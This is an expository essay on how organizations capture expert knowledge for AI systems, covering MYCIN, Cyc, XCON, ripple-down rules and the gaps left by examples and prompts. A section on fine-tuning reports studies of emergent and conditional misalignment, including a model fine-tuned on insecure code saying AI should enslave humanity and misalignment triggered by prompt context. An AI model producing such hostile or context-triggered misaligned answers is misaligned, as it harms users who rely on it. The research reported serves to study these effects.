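The teachers' decisions improved the replies considerably and random decisions made them worse, so the missing judgments mattered. But GPT-4 did equally well when it made the decisions itself. On a widely written-about task like elementary math teaching, a model can apparently supply much of what the record omits once someone tells it which decisions to make. It has less information to draw on when the missing judgment depends on facts specific to one company, such as its lawyers' view of apologies.

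Examples also usually leave out the options that the expert considered and rejected. The reply about the shrunken jumper shows the decision to refuse a refund. But if the head of customer service also considered offering a discount on the next order and rejected it for fear of encouraging false claims, the reply doesn't show that. A model could later offer the discount without contradicting any of its examples.

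An expert's skill sometimes lies in choosing not to act, which may leave no record. Wang and colleagues found their excerpts by searching for places where a tutor asked a question, the child answered, and the tutor used a stock phrase that signals a mistake. This search would have missed cases where a tutor let a small slip pass to avoid interrupting a child who was making progress. Steps extracted from these excerpts can therefore describe how to correct a mistake but not when to leave one alone.

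The way an organization collects examples can make some omissions visible. GPT-4o was given each teacher's reply alongside a novice's reply to the same mistake, so it could compare the two to find what the teacher had added, changed or removed. Most archives contain only the expert's version. A company could get a similar contrast by having the model draft a reply and saving the draft along with the expert's correction. If the expert deleted an apology, for example, that would be much easier to notice with the draft than from the final reply alone.

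Another approach is to let the model acquire the knowledge through practice. Programs that write code for a company's existing software often don't know the business rules and conventions that developers pick up on the job but never document. *PRAXIS* (2026) has such a program work through simulated development tasks in the company's code, saves what it learns, and brings up the relevant lessons when the program next works on that part of the code. This is easier in software, where a program can often run its code to see whether it works, than in customer service, where mistakes made while practicing would affect real customers.

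Organizations can also record experts as they work. *Expert Mind* (2026) proposes doing this in the energy industry by combining structured interviews with thinking aloud. An expert who thinks aloud may mention a cue or a rejected option that would never appear in the finished work, but would still leave out steps that have become automatic. The head of customer service could talk through each complaint while answering it, and the company could save the commentary with the reply. With only four replies, this would take little extra time.

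## What happens in cases that neither the rules nor the examples foresaw?

Suppose a customer tells the clothing company that a button came off a child's coat and her toddler nearly choked on it. The company caused the problem, so its first rule applies: apologize and put it right. A program that followed the rule literally would print an apology and order a new button. The four sample replies don't mention injuries either, but a language model given those replies would probably draw on its prior to ask whether the child was all right and advise the mother to put the coat away. But neither the prior nor the examples would show that this company wants its safety team to see every such report the same day.

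### Brittle programs

McCarthy, a computer scientist at Stanford, called expert systems "brittle" in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984). He meant that they were hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had planned, and that they usually did not detect when a problem was beyond their limits.

The main example was MYCIN. If a doctor entered that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline, an antibiotic, and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die of untreated diarrhea long before the two weeks were up.

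MYCIN's vocabulary included bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection and antibiotics, but not illness or death, so its rules could not express that a treatment is useless if the patient dies first. McCarthy acknowledged that a doctor would know to treat the diarrhea, and thought that MYCIN did reasonably well if its users had common sense and understood its limits. Some specialists thought MYCIN would be fit to sell to doctors if someone kept it up to date, while others thought it was nowhere near usable outside experiments. McCarthy suspected that the second view came partly from programmers' habit of assuming that their users are idiots.

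Other gaps were easy to notice. Doctors came to understand Legionnaires' disease only after MYCIN was finished, and when a user typed in the name of a new bacterium, the program printed "unrecognized response". This was unhelpful but fairly safe, because the doctor learned at once to look elsewhere. The cholera case was more dangerous because MYCIN accepted the input and printed an ordinary-looking recommendation.

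MYCIN's builders later advised choosing problems that fit a "closed world", in which a limited vocabulary can describe every case. *Major Lessons from This Work* notes that MYCIN could identify organisms only from a fixed list of 120. The builders had intended to test MYCIN on hospital wards but never did, so nobody learned how often doctors would have run into a case like cholera.

### Writing down common sense

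Doug Lenat thought the solution was to give programs the general knowledge they lacked. In 1984, he started Cyc, a project to write common sense into a computer by hand. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) argued in *CYC* that when people's specialist knowledge fails, they fall back on more general knowledge, such as the fact that an object can't be in two places at once, and on analogies with other fields. An expert system connected to Cyc would be able to do the same.

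The team encoded the facts in encyclopedia articles, then added whatever each writer had assumed readers already knew. To illustrate how much writers leave unstated, they used two sentences that McCarthy had suggested: "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." Any reader infers that Wellington was still alive and had heard the news. To infer this, a program needs to be told that people react only to events they are aware of, that they must be alive to be aware of anything, and that news of a famous person's death spreads, especially to rivals.

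A one-volume encyclopedia had about 30,000 articles, most of them one paragraph long. The team assumed that one person could encode a paragraph a day, so they estimated about 150 person-years of work and planned for roughly a decade. Each early article required dozens of new pieces of common sense, but they guessed that after the first few thousand articles, only one in ten would require a new piece.

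In a later article, also called *CYC*, Lenat (1995) recalled that the founders had known they had "little chance of success" but saw no alternative. Lenat reported that the project had by then taken 100 person-years and produced about a million handwritten statements. In *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), Yuxi Liu puts the eventual total at about 30 million statements, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. Lenat had predicted that Cyc would eventually know enough to learn by reading, but Liu concludes that this never happened.

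Cyc did have some practical uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a version that let doctors search for patients with a particular complication by typing a request in English. Another version flagged possible insider dealing after processing an old organizational chart. The chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other, so Cyc could infer that they knew each other.

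It is hard to judge how much Cyc reduced brittleness, because few outsiders could examine it. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes Cyc's reception outside Lenat's company as lukewarm and suggests that this may have been because the system was closed.

Lenat continued to defend the approach in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023), which argued that a program like Cyc can show every step of its reasoning and the source of each piece of knowledge. Lenat and Marcus thought a trustworthy system should also have an accurate model of its own knowledge, so that it doesn't present wild guesses as confidently as well-supported answers. They acknowledged that a logic rich enough to express anything people can say in English normally runs far too slowly, but said Cyc had ways around this.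 For contrast, they described ChatGPT stating that Romeo kills himself and then, when asked whether Romeo dies in the play, answering that there was no way to know. That was a 2023 model, and mistakes of this kind are a much weaker argument against today's models.

### Warning when a case looks unfamiliar

Compton's group in Sydney took an approach that required much less work than Cyc. They left the gaps in the program's knowledge but had it warn the user when a case was unlike earlier ones. In *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits*, Compton, Preston and colleagues mention the "pregnant male", a possibly apocryphal patient. An expert system declared him pregnant from his laboratory results because it lacked the information that only females become pregnant.

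The group built the warnings into ripple-down rules, their method in which an expert corrects a running program case by case. For each path through the rules, the program stored the values of every attribute from earlier cases, such as a patient's sex, or the highest and lowest values if the attribute was a number, such as a hormone level. If a new case followed the same path but had a value outside the stored set or range, the program gave its usual conclusion with a warning to check it.

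At the clothing company, the rule about washing damage might have applied so far only to items that cost between 20 and 90 dollars. If someone then complained about a 900-dollar wedding dress, the program would draft the standard reply and add a warning. Nobody would need to have written a rule about wedding dresses or realized beforehand that price could matter.

Compton and colleagues tested the method on 21,822 sets of thyroid results. They started with an empty rule base and replaced the human expert with a simulated one, built from rules induced by machine learning. In the most realistic version of the test, the simulated expert corrected an error only if the program had given a warning. Over its whole development, the program was wrong in 2.8 percent of cases. It gave a warning for 86 percent of those errors, which left undetected errors in 0.4 percent of cases. It also gave unnecessary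 warnings in about 15 percent of cases. In total, a person would have had to check 17 or 18 percent of the program's conclusions instead of all of them.

The program missed errors because it checked each attribute separately. In nearly all of the missed thyroid cases that the researchers examined, several results were slightly abnormal. None was outside the recorded range, but the combination required a different conclusion. Under the same conditions, the program missed 8 percent of the errors in the thyroid data and 28 percent in tic-tac-toe, where an X in one corner means nothing without the other squares.

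In an earlier trial with a human expert, the warnings had caught every error, but about 40 percent of cases had an unnecessary warning. The expert could dismiss most of these at a glance. For example, the program warned when a hormone that signals an underactive thyroid was higher than ever before, although this made an underactive thyroid more likely.

### The arithmetic of coverage

Even a thorough expert cannot foresee every case, so warnings are still necessary. If a case has 20 yes-or-no features, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible combinations. Fifty examples can match at most 50 of them, or about 0.005 percent.

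Rules cover more cases because they ignore most features. A rule with two conditions applies to a quarter of the combinations, or 262,144 cases, whatever the values of the other 18 features. This makes a modest rule base practical, but the rule also applies to many cases that its author never considered. Asking the author about them may not help much. Compton and colleagues found that experts began to speculate when asked about patterns outside their experience.

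Most of the million combinations will never occur, so knowing how often a kind of case occurs is more useful than counting combinations. If a kind of case makes up a share p of all cases, the chance that n randomly chosen examples include none of that kind is (1 − p)ⁿ. If 1 percent of complaints are of a certain kind, the chance that 50 such examples include none of them is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 percent.

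| Share of all complaints | Chance of no example among 4 | Among 50 | Among 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66% | 0.5% | Almost 0% |
| 1% | 96% | 60% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 99.6% | 95% | 74% |

If a company gets 1,000 complaints a month and 1 percent are of a certain kind, it will see about ten of that kind each month. But a random set of 50 examples, the number OpenAI suggests starting with for fine-tuning, will more often than not include none of them. If there are 20 kinds that each make up 1 percent, they account for a fifth of all complaints, and 50 random examples will miss about 12 of the 20 kinds on average. With 300 examples, the average falls to about one.

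An expert who deliberately picks unusual cases can include more of them than chance would, but only the kinds that come to mind. A company could also sort its past complaints into types and take a few from each. That would include rare problems that have already happened, but it would miss any that haven't, such as the first near-choking.

### How a language model fills the gaps

A learning program like ID3 had little basis for handling a kind of case that was missing from its training examples. A language model still has its prior, so how well it handles such a case depends largely on how often that prior matches what the organization would have wanted.

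In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models meet requirements that a prompt leaves out. They collected 20 requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. At least one of three annotators considered each requirement important. Each prompt stated ten of the requirements for its task and omitted the other ten. The researchers then checked how often responses from three models met each requirement. They counted an unstated requirement as guessed if at least 98 percent of responses met it.

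| Unstated requirements | Share that models guessed |
|---|---|
| All | 41.1% |
| About format | 70.7% |
| Conditional | 22.9% |

A conditional requirement applies only in certain cases, such as mentioning visas if the trip is abroad. These requirements most resemble coverage gaps, and models guessed fewer than a quarter of them. The 98 percent threshold is strict, so a model that failed to guess a requirement may still have met it most of the time. But a company that handles thousands of messages would care about the times it didn't.

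Stating every requirement in the prompt doesn't fully solve the problem either. Models met a requirement 98.7 percent of the time on average when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements, the average fell to 85.0 percent for GPT-4o and 79.7 percent for Llama 3.3 70B.

People also tend to write down the wrong things. Some of the 60 requirements came from prompts that developers had published, and models still met 65.2 percent of those when the researchers left them out. R1's experts had described the ordinary steps and forgotten the exceptions. R1 did need to be given the ordinary steps, but a language model would often have followed them anyway.

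Yang and colleagues tested instructions rather than examples, and their models are now old. The most capable of the three, o3-mini, guessed the most, at 44.7 percent, so newer models may well guess more. But greater capability helps mainly with requirements that a sensible outsider could work out. An outsider could work out that a child's safety comes before a refund, but would have to be told that this company's safety team wants a report by the end of the day.

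### When training on one task changes others

Fine-tuning can change the model's prior, even in areas unrelated to the examples, so we can't assume, as we have so far, that the prior stays the same wherever the examples give no guidance.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer programming requests with code containing security flaws that the user had not asked for and was not told about. According to Nature Asia (2026), the fine-tuned model produced insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, meaning harmful or hostile to human interests, to about 20 percent of a selected set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave none. When asked for philosophical thoughts, the fine-tuned model wrote that artificial intelligence should enslave humanity. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment.

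*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. So flaws in the code alone were apparently not enough to cause it. In Bayesian terms, a helpful assistant would give flawed code to a teacher who asked for it, but would be unlikely to slip it into someone's program. Thousands of answers with flaws slipped in are therefore evidence that the assistant is malicious, and a malicious assistant gives bad answers to other questions too.

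Standard tests can miss the effect. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of questions, including one from a user who was bored on a road trip. When the user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 percent of the answers were misaligned. They also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when the code made up 90 percent of the mixture, fewer than 0.4 percent of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but the share rose to 25 percent when the prompt asked for answers in a Python template. The apparently harmless teaching examples also caused misalignment in GPT-4.1 when the test questions resembled the training prompts.

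Good examples with bad side effects are a more relevant concern for most organizations than sabotage, because experts who supply demonstrations aren't trying to do harm. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) found such side effects in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*. In one experiment, they fine-tuned four small models on about 1,000 examples in which keeping or sharing data was good practice, such as retaining research data so that others could check a result. They then asked the models about situations where privacy mattered, such as what to do with the personal data of an app's users. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0.2–2.4 percent before training, depending on the model, to 11.9–31.2 percent afterward. Examples about selecting farm animals by sex had an even larger effect on questions about equality between men and women, where the share rose from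 0.6–3.4 percent to 29.2–51.1 percent.

Scores on general alignment tests barely changed. Adding good examples from the affected area helped, but mixing in general safety examples did not reliably help. The training examples, like the rule about croaking frogs, were sound only in their own context. Bakman and colleagues trace the mistake to the model's internal representations. Before training, the model represents questions about research data and app data similarly, so training that changes its response to one also changes its response to the other.

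For example, if the clothing company fine-tuned a model on many replies that rightly refuse refunds for badly washed wool, the model might also refuse a refund for a faulty zip. However, Bakman and colleagues wrote their test questions to resemble the training examples, and rewording the questions weakened the effect without eliminating it. Their models were also far smaller than the ones most companies use, and a few dozen examples could affect a large model much less.

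Examples in the prompt can also affect answers on unrelated subjects. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) put eight pieces of reckless advice about money or extreme sports in a prompt and then asked about other subjects. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers 30 to 32 percentage points more often when the prompt presented the advice as an assistant's replies than when the prompt presented the same advice as documents to consult. In one case, the model advised a user who felt isolated after moving abroad to cut off their existing social support.

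The effect was weaker in Grok 4.1, and the researchers found none in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5. Safe advice caused no misalignment in Gemini, even with an instruction to continue in the same style. A company with sound examples therefore has little to fear from this effect. But if a few careless replies get into the set, some models may copy the carelessness as well as the content, because demonstrations are meant to be continued.

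### Why the effect spreads

Researchers disagree about the cause of emergent misalignment. Some think that training gives the model a malicious persona that shows up in all sorts of conversations. Others have found that different kinds of harmful training shift the model's internal activity in a similar direction, which suggests a common mechanism. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) argues that the behavior simply spreads to prompts that resemble the training data.

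To test this, they collected 822 real chatbot prompts that a model could answer in a harmful way. Before any harmful training, they measured how far the model's internal representation of each prompt was from the average for the training prompts. They then trained the model and scored how harmful its answers were. Across 12 combinations of models and training sets, distance and harmfulness had an average rank correlation of −0.73, so answers tended to be less harmful the further a prompt was from the training data. In the untrained models, the correlation was close to zero.

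Format mattered as well as content. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, the rate of misaligned answers fell by about half on average. The shared direction was also less general than it had seemed. Models trained on different sets of bad advice shifted in similar directions, but a model trained on insecure code shifted in a very different one. When the researchers merely instructed a model to be evil, distance made no difference, which they take as evidence against the persona explanation.

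That last step is less convincing. Dubiński and colleagues think a model may learn a persona that appears only when a prompt resembles the training data, which would also produce a correlation with distance. The harmfulness scores are also rough, since the grading model's ratings had a correlation of only about 0.6 with human ratings. But under either explanation, an organization should test a fine-tuned model on cases that are close to its examples but call for a different response. The faulty zip would be a better test for the clothing company than a general set of safety questions.

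### Noticing an unfamiliar case

A language model handles most unforeseen cases clearly better than a rule base does. If asked to treat a cholera patient, it would almost certainly mention replacing fluids, because nearly everything written about treating cholera does. The model learns from its training text much of what Cyc's team tried to write down by hand.

The drawback is that gaps become harder to notice. MYCIN printed "unrecognized response" for an unknown bacterium, and the soybean program sometimes gave no diagnosis. Users could therefore sometimes tell that a rule base did not cover their case, though not reliably, as the cholera case shows. A language model normally gives a complete answer even when a case was not foreseen. Demonstrations can disguise the gap by making the answer to an unforeseen complaint sound like the head of customer service. A manager who skimmed the reply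 about the coat button would find it kind, practical and in the right style, and might not notice that nobody had told the safety team.

A model can in principle point out that a case is unfamiliar, as a new employee would, but research on unclear requests suggests it may not do so reliably. Yang and colleagues cite several studies from 2025 in which models often failed to detect ambiguous requests. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) describes earlier work in which chatbots given incomplete questions sometimes hedged, sometimes refused and sometimes asked for clarification.

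This evidence is indirect because a model could be good at spotting vague questions and still fail to notice that a clear message, like the one about the button, resembles none of the examples. The studies also tested models from 2025 or earlier, so they don't settle how well current ones would do.

The clothing company could instruct its model to pass a complaint to a person whenever the examples don't cover it. But every complaint differs from the four examples in some way, so the model would have to decide which differences matter. If it is too cautious, the staff will get many ordinary complaints, just as the expert in Sydney got unnecessary warnings on 40 percent of cases. If it is not cautious enough, the complaint about the button will get only a friendly reply. A separate program could apply Compton's check to order details such as price and type of item, without relying on the model's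 judgment.

The company can also measure how well the instruction works before relying on it. It could remove every example of one kind of complaint, such as damage in the wash, and give the model a batch of those complaints mixed with familiar ones. The share of washing complaints that the model answers without flagging corresponds to Compton's missed errors, and the share of familiar complaints that it flags corresponds to the false warnings. The company would have to repeat this with several kinds of complaint, because a model that flags shrunken jumpers may still miss loose buttons.

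## Why were rule bases so costly to maintain, and what reduced the cost?

Whenever someone notices a mistake in an expert system, the people who maintain its rules have more work to do. For example, McDermott got XCON, the Digital Equipment Corporation's program for configuring computer orders, which he called R1, through its first test in late 1979 with less than a person-year of effort. By 1986, according to Bobrow and colleagues, its development had taken more than 50 person-years. Maintenance was still expensive, but the savings easily justified it.

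### How XCON grew

The program had about 750 rules when Carnegie Mellon delivered it in 1980, according to Polit's *R1 And Beyond*, an insider's account of AI at Digital. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year. The counts in between come from different people and do not rise steadily.

| Date | Rules | Source |
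|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | About 250 | McDermott |
| September 1979 | About 750 | McDermott |
| June 1980 | About 500, after a rewrite | McDermott |
| December 1980 | About 850 | McDermott |
| About 1981 | About 1,000, when Digital's staff took over | Polit |
| 1983 or 1984 | 2,500 | Polit |
| By 1986 | About 3,500 | Bobrow and colleagues |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Soloway and colleagues |

The rule count fell in 1980 because the program was rewritten in a newer version of its programming language. Polit's figure of 750 is the size of the first version, which was replaced within months. The jump from 3,500 to 6,200 is harder to explain. Bobrow and colleagues may have used a count that was a few years old, or the two counts may cover different sets of rules.

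If half of 6,200 rules changed in a year, Digital's staff were changing about 60 rules a week.

### New products and new demands

Bobrow and colleagues give the purpose of about 2,500 of the rules that Digital added to the first version.

| Purpose of the new rules | Share |
|---|---|
| Major refinements of the program's knowledge | Just under 40% |
| Minor refinements to its output | 10% |
| New types of computer | About 35% |
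| A wider task, such as laying out cables | About 15% |

About half of this growth happened because Digital wanted the program to configure more kinds of machine and do more with each one. The rules added for this would have been necessary even if the first 750 had been perfect.

Some of the new demands surprised the developers. In July 1980, a factory manager complained that the program added missing components to incomplete orders. McDermott was shocked, because adding them was one of the main reasons for building the program. But about a fifth of orders arrived incomplete, and the factory assembled what it could and asked the customer about the rest. A diagram that included components nobody had ordered was no use for this. McDermott and two colleagues at Digital therefore made the program configure such orders twice, once with the missing components added and once without the parts that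 depended on them. This took about 50 rules.

Between June and December 1980, the program grew by about 350 rules. About 250 gave it new abilities like this one, and only about 100 added knowledge that the factories' problem reports had shown was missing.

AT&T faced similar pressure with PROSE, a program that configured telephone equipment. Digital had estimated that 40 to 50 percent of XCON's product knowledge changed each year, and *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) reports that some AT&T products changed nearly as fast. The timing of the changes was a bigger problem than the amount, because customers could not order a new feature through PROSE until someone had added it. The maintainers therefore had to keep to the product designers' timetable. They also could not work out some rules from the equipment,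 because the marketing department had imposed them or because they existed to make ordering simpler.

### Errors found in use

The other half of XCON's growth came from improving what the program already did. Digital nearly canceled the project three times. Bobrow and colleagues attribute this to a belief that an expert system would be an instant expert. When the prototype kept making mistakes, people doubted the technology, although a new employee would also have needed time to learn.

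Digital assigned a specific person to each type of problem the factories reported. Many of the repairs did not involve rules. The program also relied on a database of eight to ten facts about each component, and no single source at Digital contained them all. Collecting them for the first 420 components took about three person-months, and every new component added more work.

Changing products cannot explain the whole cost, because a rule base may keep needing changes even in a stable field. *Knowledge maintenance* (Menzies, 1999) cites Compton's experience with an expert system that always needed one more essential change. One would expect this if experts remember exceptions only when they see a mistake, because the rare cases that reveal those mistakes turn up over years.

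### When a correct change breaks something else

Adding a rule took a lot of work because the rules did not work independently of one another. Suppose the clothing company has a program that answers complaints about deliveries. When several rules fit a complaint, the program applies only the one with the most conditions, which is a simplified version of the preference for special cases in XCON's language. The company starts with two rules.

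1. If a parcel is late, apologize.
2. If a parcel is late and the customer paid for express delivery, apologize and refund the express fee.

After a storm, the head of customer service notices that the program is apologizing for the weather. An engineer adds another rule.

3. If a parcel is late, it left the warehouse on time, and a storm closed the roads, explain the delay without apologizing.

The engineer reruns the complaint that prompted the change, and the reply is now right. But another customer paid for express delivery and had a parcel stuck in the same storm. Before the change, the express rule fit best, and this customer would have got the fee back. Now the storm rule matches on three conditions and the express rule on only two, so the customer gets an explanation and no refund. Nobody touched the express rule, and someone who read either rule on its own would find nothing wrong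 with it.

The engineer could add a fourth rule for express parcels in storms, but that rule might override one about gifts. Any two rules could clash, so the number of possible clashes grows much faster than the number of rules. There are three pairs among three rules, 280,875 among 750, and about 19 million among 6,200.

Most pairs of rules in XCON could never clash, because McDermott had grouped the rules by subtask. In 1981, he reported that the program had acquired new abilities with almost no change to its existing rules. But he warned in the same article that adding knowledge bit by bit tends to make a rule base convoluted and hard to understand. During the 1980 rewrite, the team cut about 150 rules by removing repetition, finding more general rules and simplifying the program's strategies. McDermott was surprised that the rewrite took four person-months, and he expected the program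 to need at least one more rewrite.

### Rewriting the rules and training the staff

By 1987, XCON performed satisfactorily but was getting harder to change, according to Soloway and colleagues. Digital had developed a new rule language, RIME, and was writing XCON's successor in it. In *RIME*, Bachant (1988) describes the language as a programming methodology that helps knowledge engineers design and develop an expert system. Bachant also saw it as groundwork for a tool that might one day acquire knowledge automatically.

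*Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability* (Yen, Juang and MacGregor, 1991) describes XCON's upkeep as a nightmare. One of the main causes it gives is that the rules in a large system usually did not state their purpose, so a maintainer had to work it out before changing anything. Programs also chose among competing rules using built-in preferences that were not written in the rules, which made the programs' behavior hard to predict.

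Yen and colleagues built their own system, in which whoever writes a rule has to name the operation the rule performs and decide, for each operation, how the program should choose among the methods that fit. For example, a program that reports on the state of a car should give every warning that applies, including low tire pressure and low brake fluid, rather than pick one. If the clothing company had treated apologizing and refunding as separate operations, a storm rule about apologies could not have canceled anyone's refund.

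Digital also divided XCON's rules into modules. Wright and colleagues explain that the product knowledge had become too complex for one person to maintain, so each maintainer specialized in part of it. The savings from RIME and the modules are unclear. Soloway and colleagues assessed the new version's potential while Digital was still writing it.

For PROSE, AT&T mostly recorded what counts as a valid product rather than the steps for configuring one. One type of shelf, for instance, had seven slots for two kinds of circuit pack, so its description limited the number of one kind to seven minus the number of the other. The program could use the same description to produce an order or to check one that a customer had drawn up. The language also detected contradictions, often before anyone ran the program. Wright and colleagues reported that this made maintenance much easier, although they were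 judging their own system.

XCON's upkeep also required trained people. In 1980, Digital planned a group of 12: a manager, three people to collect data, five to maintain and extend the rules, and three to work on how other departments used the program. The people working on the rules took about three months to become proficient in the programming language. Polit recalls that the group, mostly engineers without expertise in AI, needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon to take charge of the whole system.

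The group then had no time to maintain a second expert system, so Digital had to train more people. It eventually set up a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

Even with trained staff, the people who knew how to configure computers could not correct the program themselves. They had to explain each correction to an engineer, who had to work out where to add it safely among thousands of rules.

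### Corrections that stay where the expert made them

Compton's group in Sydney had the same problem on a smaller scale. Garvan ES1, their program for commenting on thyroid tests, had been in routine use since 1984 and produced about 6,000 interpretations a year. Its roughly 650 rules had become hard to maintain. The group's ripple-down rules keep an expert's reason in the context where the expert gave it and limit how far a change can spread.

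In the simplest version, every case gets exactly one conclusion. Each rule can have two links, one to the rule the program tries next if the conditions hold and one to the rule it tries if they don't. The program follows these links from the first rule and gives the conclusion of the last rule whose conditions held. In the pure form of the method, an expert who disagrees with a conclusion adds an exception, and nobody edits or deletes existing rules.

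Suppose the clothing company starts again with ripple-down rules. The program stores each rule with its cornerstone case, the case that prompted someone to add the rule.

| Rule | When the program tries it | Reply | Cornerstone case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default, which always holds | First | Pass the complaint to a person | None |
| The parcel is late | Next | Apologize | Shoes that sat in the warehouse for a week |
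| The customer paid for express delivery | If the parcel is late | Apologize and refund the express fee | A dress that the warehouse sent by ordinary post |

A customer now complains about a coat that the storm delayed. The parcel is late, so the second rule holds. The customer did not pay for express delivery, so the express rule fails. The second rule is the last one that held, so the program drafts an apology.

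The head of customer service rejects the draft and enters the right conclusion, which is to explain the delay without apologizing. The program displays the new complaint, about a coat, beside the cornerstone case of the rule that produced the mistake, which is about a pair of shoes. It lists three differences: a storm delayed only the coat, only the shoes left the warehouse late, and the items are different. The head of customer service picks the storm as the reason for the different reply.

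The program turns this choice into a new rule, the storm rule, and attaches it where the error arose, so it will be tried only when a parcel is late and the express rule does not apply. The program then checks the new rule against the cornerstone cases. The complaint about the shoes still gets an apology, because no storm delayed them. The complaint about the dress never reaches the storm rule, because the express rule applies to it.

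Under the ordinary rules, the customer who complained about the express parcel in the storm got no refund. The program applies the express rule to that complaint instead, so the customer gets the fee back. If the head of customer service dislikes the apology in the reply, another exception can remove it without affecting anyone else.

Gaines and Compton, in *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases*, explain why this works. A new rule can change the conclusion only for cases that one particular existing rule would otherwise have determined, so the expert has to consider only those cases, however large the rule base has become. Editing the faulty rule directly would be riskier, because the expert would also have to consider cases that belong to the rule above it.

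A bad rule can still pass the cornerstone check. If the head of customer service had picked "the item is a coat", the new rule would have passed, because the replies about the shoes and the dress would have stayed the same. But the company would then have stopped apologizing to most people whose coats were late.

The rebuilt version of Garvan ES1 gave a patient the wrong diagnosis, using a rule that had previously applied to only one other patient. Gaines and Compton list three relevant differences between the two patients. To correct the error, the expert chose only one of them, that the new patient was recorded as sick. A rule that included all three would have applied to fewer future patients.

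Sometimes a new case matches an old one on every recorded feature but needs a different conclusion. The expert can then add a feature that distinguishes them, such as whether a storm closed the roads. A program like ID3 cannot add features because it works from a fixed set.

### How much time the method saved

When the group rebuilt Garvan ES1, they replaced about 650 complicated rules with about 550 simpler ones. Gaines and Compton report that the rate of adding rules rose from about two a day to ten an hour, or roughly 40-fold assuming an eight-hour day. Some of that increase may have come from rebuilding an existing system, since the old program already contained much of the knowledge.

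PEIRS, which commented on a wider range of laboratory tests at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney, is better evidence because it was a new system. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* reports that a doctor training in chemical pathology built its rule base, adding about 200 rules before the system went into use and about 1,800 while it was running. XCON had needed a dedicated group of engineers when it had about half as many rules. The laboratory using PEIRS issued about 500 reports a day, and a pathologist checked the comments on the roughly 100 that received them.

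Members of the PEIRS group and others then founded Pacific Knowledge Systems to sell the method to laboratories. The laboratories' pathologists build the rule bases, sometimes starting with rules that the company's staff wrote. The median time to add a rule is about a minute or two.

*Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* describes a rule base that grew to 3,000 rules over eight years. Adding rules took about 28 hours in the first year and about ten hours or less in each later year. Customers have built over 800 rule bases, the largest with about 16,000 rules. Pathologists learn to use the software in a few days, whereas Digital's maintainers needed a 14-week course and an apprenticeship.

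Many of these figures come from the company, in which Compton has a small shareholding. The time per rule also leaves out the work of reading the report, noticing that the comment is wrong and seeing which result makes it wrong, all of which a pathologist does before starting to add a rule. The software only has to record that reason. The fall in hours after the first year is reassuring only if pathologists were still checking enough reports to notice mistakes.

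The comparison with XCON is also uneven because choosing a comment for a laboratory report is a much smaller job than configuring a computer, which took XCON about 1,000 steps with an average of three possible paths at each. Laboratories may also introduce new tests more slowly than Digital introduced new components. Ripple-down rules clearly reduced the cost of correcting rules for interpreting laboratory results, but these figures don't show that they would have cut XCON's costs nearly as much.

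Ripple-down rules have also worked outside laboratories. IBM used a modified version to clean up Indian street addresses. It did about as well as programs trained on examples when the addresses came from the region that supplied the training data. It did much better than those programs on addresses from all of India, presumably because the people who wrote the rules understood what an address should look like. Better performance on unfamiliar data should also mean fewer corrections later. But nearly every company known to have adopted ripple-down rules had someone who had used them before, so less experienced users might not do as well.

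### Costs that remained

Because each correction is local, experts may have to enter the same knowledge several times. The clothing company's storm rule applies only to late parcels. If rain from the same storm soaks a parcel that arrives on time, the head of customer service has to mention the storm again in a different part of the tree. If the company later decides to apologize for storms after all, someone has to override every copy.

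Richards illustrates the problem with a tree of five rules that identify animals. If the expert later wants each conclusion to include the type of animal, such as amphibian or mammal, each rule needs an exception, making ten rules in total. Compton's group reduced this repetition with a version that can give several conclusions for one case. One rule can then identify a frog while another identifies all amphibians, so the same change results in eight rules. Pacific Knowledge Systems uses this version. The newer version isn't always more compact, though. If the expert had wanted both conclusions from the start, it would have needed six rules, while the single-conclusion version would have needed five.

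Ripple-down rules also depend on someone noticing mistakes, because an error that nobody notices never leads to an exception. Across Pacific Knowledge Systems' customers, more than 80 percent of reports with patient-specific comments now go out without a person checking them. This saves a lot of time but leaves fewer chances to find errors. What counts as an error can also depend on who is checking, since two pathologists may build different rule bases for the same job.

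Ripple-down rules may be less suited to tasks with complicated outputs. The British company Erudine used them to replace old business software. An analyst looked at each case the old software had processed and wrote rules to reproduce the result. Picking out the feature that distinguished two cases may have been as quick as in a laboratory, but some results were so complex that constructing them was a major task. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* suggests this may have held the company back, but calls the idea speculation and notes that Erudine reportedly failed because large customers didn't pay their bills.

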